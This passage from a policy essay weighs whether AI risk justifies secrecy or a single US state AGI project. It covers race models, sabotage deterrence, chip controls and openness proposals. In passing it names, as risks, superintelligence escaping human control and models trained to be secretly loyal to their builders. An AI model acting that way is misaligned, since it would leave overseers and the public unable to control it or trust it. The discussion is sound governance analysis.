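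Meta and Nvidia have interests on the other side and have mostly acted on them. Meta has published open models, Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, and neither would gain from a slowdown. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 Zuckerberg and Huang stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by taking their concerns to Trump. Musk joined them, although he also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace that September.

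## Does danger justify secrecy and a state project?

A government cannot work out how to respond to the danger of AI from a company's motives for warning about it. Even if the labs are right that within a few years someone could build a superintelligence that escapes human control, it does not follow that the state should build it first or that the work should be secret. Those measures help only if they make a catastrophe less likely than other measures would, and people who fully accept the warnings disagree about whether they do.

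### The case for a single project

The main argument for putting one project in charge is that it would end the race between American labs. Each lab loses customers, staff and investors if it falls behind, so each has a reason to skip precautions that take time. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a merger would reduce this pressure but doubt the reduction would be large. Teams inside a single project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible.

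A single project might also be easier to guard. Spies can currently choose the lab with the weakest defenses, whereas one project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the intelligence agencies. But it would be a more tempting target, and a large enough project could have more people to bribe and more buildings to break into than the separate labs had. Hadshar and Davidson think the AI models' weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. One project would therefore keep the weights from terrorists and criminals more reliably than from China, which has the money and skill to keep trying.

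Supporters add that officials answer to voters and courts, while a chief executive answers to a board. Aschenbrenner preferred a state project partly for this reason. But voters and courts can hold officials to account only if they know what the project is doing, and secrecy makes that difficult.

With a single project, the government would also have only one project to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists central control over safeguards and limits on the spread of dangerous models among the main advantages of a national project. But someone would have to notice the danger first, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a team separate from the people responsible for reducing the risk estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Even then, an order to stop would bind only the American project.

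### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about competition as a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

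A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two fully hostile teams (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know this, the weaker team can score at most 0.6, by taking no precautions. The stronger team scores 0.9 − s, so it is sure of winning only if its safety is no higher than 0.3. If it chose 0.5, its score would fall to 0.4, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The weaker team would do so, because it prefers a small chance of success to none. With the stronger team's safety limited to 0.3, the probability of disaster is 0.7.

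The paper's general formula gives the same answer. To catch a leader with safety s, a rival must be less safe by the capability gap, d, so its chance of success is s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = d/e. If the leader were any safer, the rival would do better by taking the extra risk, so the leader's safety is d/e, up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams were half as hostile, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster would fall to 0.4.

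Only the leading lab's gap to its nearest rival matters here, so merging American labs helps only if that rival is American. The table assumes full hostility between rivals and that a merged lab is no more capable than its best member.

| Capabilities before the merger | Disaster before | Disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| American leader 0.9, second American lab 0.8, Chinese lab 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| American leader 0.9, Chinese lab 0.8, second American lab 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

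Pooling the labs' chips might make the merged project more capable. If its capability reached 1.0, the probability of disaster in the second case would fall to 0.8, but it would return to 0.9 if China responded by improving just as much.

The paper also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, but American labs probably mind losing to one another less than losing to China. If enmity between American labs were only 0.2, an American rival at 0.8 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5. A fully hostile Chinese lab at 0.6 would still limit the leader to 0.3, so the merger would not make the leader any safer, even though its nearest rival was American.

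The leading American labs and the best Chinese open models are all within months of one another, so a merger would probably widen the leader's gap only a little. If complete safety took an extra year of work, even a gap of 0.3 would be a lead of less than four months.

The model's most surprising result concerns information. Suppose that the teams are fully hostile and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities of disaster:

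| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing gains less from doing so. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs that publish test scores with each new model are much closer to full knowledge.

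This is a real but limited argument for secrecy about progress. When teams are not very hostile and capability matters little, it can be safer for each team to know every team's position than to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust rivals need to reach an agreement that could let them escape the race. The model leaves out theft, regulators and teams that decide to stop.

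### The case against

Forethought expects that a single American project would lead China to centralize its own work and try harder to steal American models. China might also blockade Taiwan, a crucial source of advanced chips. A larger American lead would in principle leave more time to slow down later, but officials who had created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause when a pause was most needed.

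Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would have to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this. China would then see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

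Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this risk and find none convincing. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay hidden, but its data centers and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for precautions. Better security would not solve the problem, because leaks would help China keep up, and preventing them would give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

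A country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very rapidly, because otherwise other countries could keep up. Such rapid improvement would also make the AI harder to control. There would be little time to invent new safeguards, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system.

A successful project would also concentrate power at home. The people who ran it would have close ties to the president and no competitors. They could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer outside experts would be able to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to training and testing models, while many private companies adapt them and sell access. But a government can abandon such a limit, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring it. Their best guess is that a single project would be bad overall, mainly because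 it would concentrate power. They are very unsure, but they say readers shouldn't be confident that centralizing would be good.

A secret project might also struggle to hire. Katzke and Futerman think constant surveillance and computers cut off from the internet could deter the best researchers. They also think gathering everyone in a few places would make the project easier to destroy. The Pentagon dispute gives some support to the worry about hiring. Hundreds of Google employees signed the letter asking their bosses to refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and people like them might not move to a government site.

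Barnett and Scher rate the risks of a national project and three other paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or other bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another with sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

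These are judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which favors the halt. They think a national project's only advantage over light regulation is that it reduces misuse, and that it increases the risk of war and of a bad regime. Hadshar and Davidson disagree with MIRI about the main danger, since they put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 percent. Both pairs still oppose a single project, so the case against it does not depend on thinking that AI will probably escape control.

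### Cooperation and sabotage

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. They believe the two countries face a "trust dilemma", not a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none.

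With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back, and if it were above 10, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who expect to control a superintelligence will assume the reward is high.

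Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that builds a system despite seeing a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The government goes ahead because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. For that to happen, both governments would have to take the danger seriously, but President Trump called it a hoax in September 2026.

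*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how countries could slow the AI race without trusting each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each country holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any dangerous project, and the threat might be enough without anyone carrying it out.

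Barnett and Scher point out that this deterrent works only while governments can see into one another's projects and damage them. Security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Gladstone AI started from the same danger in 2025 but took the opposite position on secrecy. It proposed a fortified data center that, if it worked as intended, would keep those spies out and undermine the deterrent.

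### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. That comparison makes a state project look natural because a state project built the atomic bomb.

Nuclear weapons and AI began differently, however. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the American government started the atomic project, oversaw it and understood the science. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that AI's leading researchers, intellectual property and investment are mostly in the private sector. A state project would have to take over a large industry already competing for customers, and it would depend on the companies' staff to explain what it had acquired.

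AI may also differ from nuclear weapons in how its strategic value grows. Even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous. If so, a race to AGI has no clear finish line. This objection depends on progress being gradual, which people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence will not accept. The article makes a stronger point about secrecy, which is that trained models are software and companies profit from making them widely available.

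Gibbons also examines who can order a nuclear launch. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve it, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the American president's power to strike first. Anyone who models control of AI on nuclear command can therefore choose among several systems, and the American one gives a single person the most power. She argues that the US government needs more time and space to address the many threats advanced AI may pose.

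The history of the atomic bomb also shows the risk of racing a rival that has largely dropped out. American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The US Army took responsibility for the American project that same month. The Americans could not have known about Hitler's decision, and their fear was reasonable, but they spent the next three years racing Germany. In 2024, the US-China Commission called for a race to AGI without showing that China was racing to build it.

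### What the government may keep secret

American law makes it hard to impose secrecy on private AI research. The president's ordinary power to classify covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it normally doesn't cover a discovery that a lab makes with its own money. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, like the Atomic Energy Act, for the government to keep such a discovery secret against the lab's wishes.

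Courts would then test that law against the First Amendment. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, the standard Mark and Scher described in their study of AI rules. The standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The labs' warnings would probably not meet this test on their own, because they concern a whole technology over several years, while a judge would ask what harm one particular paper would do. A recipe for making a model design biological weapons might qualify, but a more efficient training method probably would not, even though it would bring superintelligence closer. The nuclear precedent is not secure either, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before an appeals court could rule on the "born classified" doctrine. Mark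 and Scher thought the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, so the government would find it easier to stop a lab from publishing those.

A state project would avoid most of these problems. People who take secret government jobs agree not to publish what they learn, and courts enforce these agreements. A government that wants secrecy therefore has a legal reason to hire AI researchers instead of regulating them, whether or not a single project is safer. The agreements would not bind a lab in China or a professor who made the same discovery independently.

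### Allies, shareholders and open research

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partnership would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining projects. Belfield thinks it would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely American project or one led by large technology companies.

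The partnership would be one of four institutions. National regulators might have to approve each frontier training run in advance, an international agency would check the regulators' work, and countries outside the system could not import the most advanced chips. Chips are a good point of control because few companies make them. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditors would learn nothing else about what the chips were computing.

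Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers could build frontier AI with fewer chips or with chips spread across many places. The plan also leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, so for years China would face a larger alliance that controlled its access to chips. This might intensify the rivalry that Katzke and Futerman fear. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a broader international project and includes a draft treaty.

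*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting investors worldwide buy shares in AI labs instead of nationalizing the labs. Foreign governments, including rivals, could own perhaps up to 20 percent each. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the company. Some data centers might be located abroad to make seizure harder. Chinese investors would profit if an American lab succeeded, so China would have somewhat less reason to race. Bostrom admits that this would not currently make America's rivals give up their own projects.

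Bostrom also argues that private ownership could be fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people, even if every American had an equal share. That distribution would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates that global stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal.

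Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model. But shareholders usually want growth, so safety would depend on regulation, which Bostrom calls "the other half of the picture" and mostly leaves to governments. He accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Officials might then have to work inside the company or form a partnership with it, which would make the company less independent of the state than he intends.

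### The case for publishing everything but the weights

The most direct challenge to secrecy comes from people who are unusually afraid of AI. AI 2040's *Plan A* has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. They earlier predicted that the AI race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Nearly all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

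The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would keep the weights and much of the training data secret. Technology companies would still own the data centers, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Anyone could ask to see code or experimental results, or buy computing time there to test the latest models. Data could leave only at about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything sent would be public. At that speed, stealing a one-terabyte file of weights would take almost 12 days.

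The plan's supporters give three main reasons for openness. First, officials now rely on technical advice from employees of the companies they are supposed to regulate. Published research would let outside scientists check the companies' claims. Second, a company would gain little from a risky new method if its competitors could copy it immediately. Third, anyone who trained a model to secretly serve a company or government would leave a public record.

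Openness would also help countries that broke the agreement. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under three policies:

- About 67 percent would leak if the research were public.
- About 47 percent would leak if researchers worked inside a secure area and outsiders saw only censored reports.
- About 14 percent would leak even if researchers could not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside.

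The plan describes these figures as very rough and says it was not written by security experts. It recommends openness on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. It predicts that the leading labs and much of the executive branch will object, and it raises the concern that labs would avoid safety tests with embarrassing results.

The racing model shows how much this plan depends on the agreement between the United States and China. Publishing all research would bring the teams' capabilities closer together. In a race between fully hostile teams, a leader with no advantage over its rivals takes no precautions, so openness without an enforceable agreement could be worse than secrecy. With an enforceable agreement, openness would make cheating easier to detect and less rewarding. But nobody could make the research secret again if the agreement collapsed, so the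 two governments would need working inspections before they published it.
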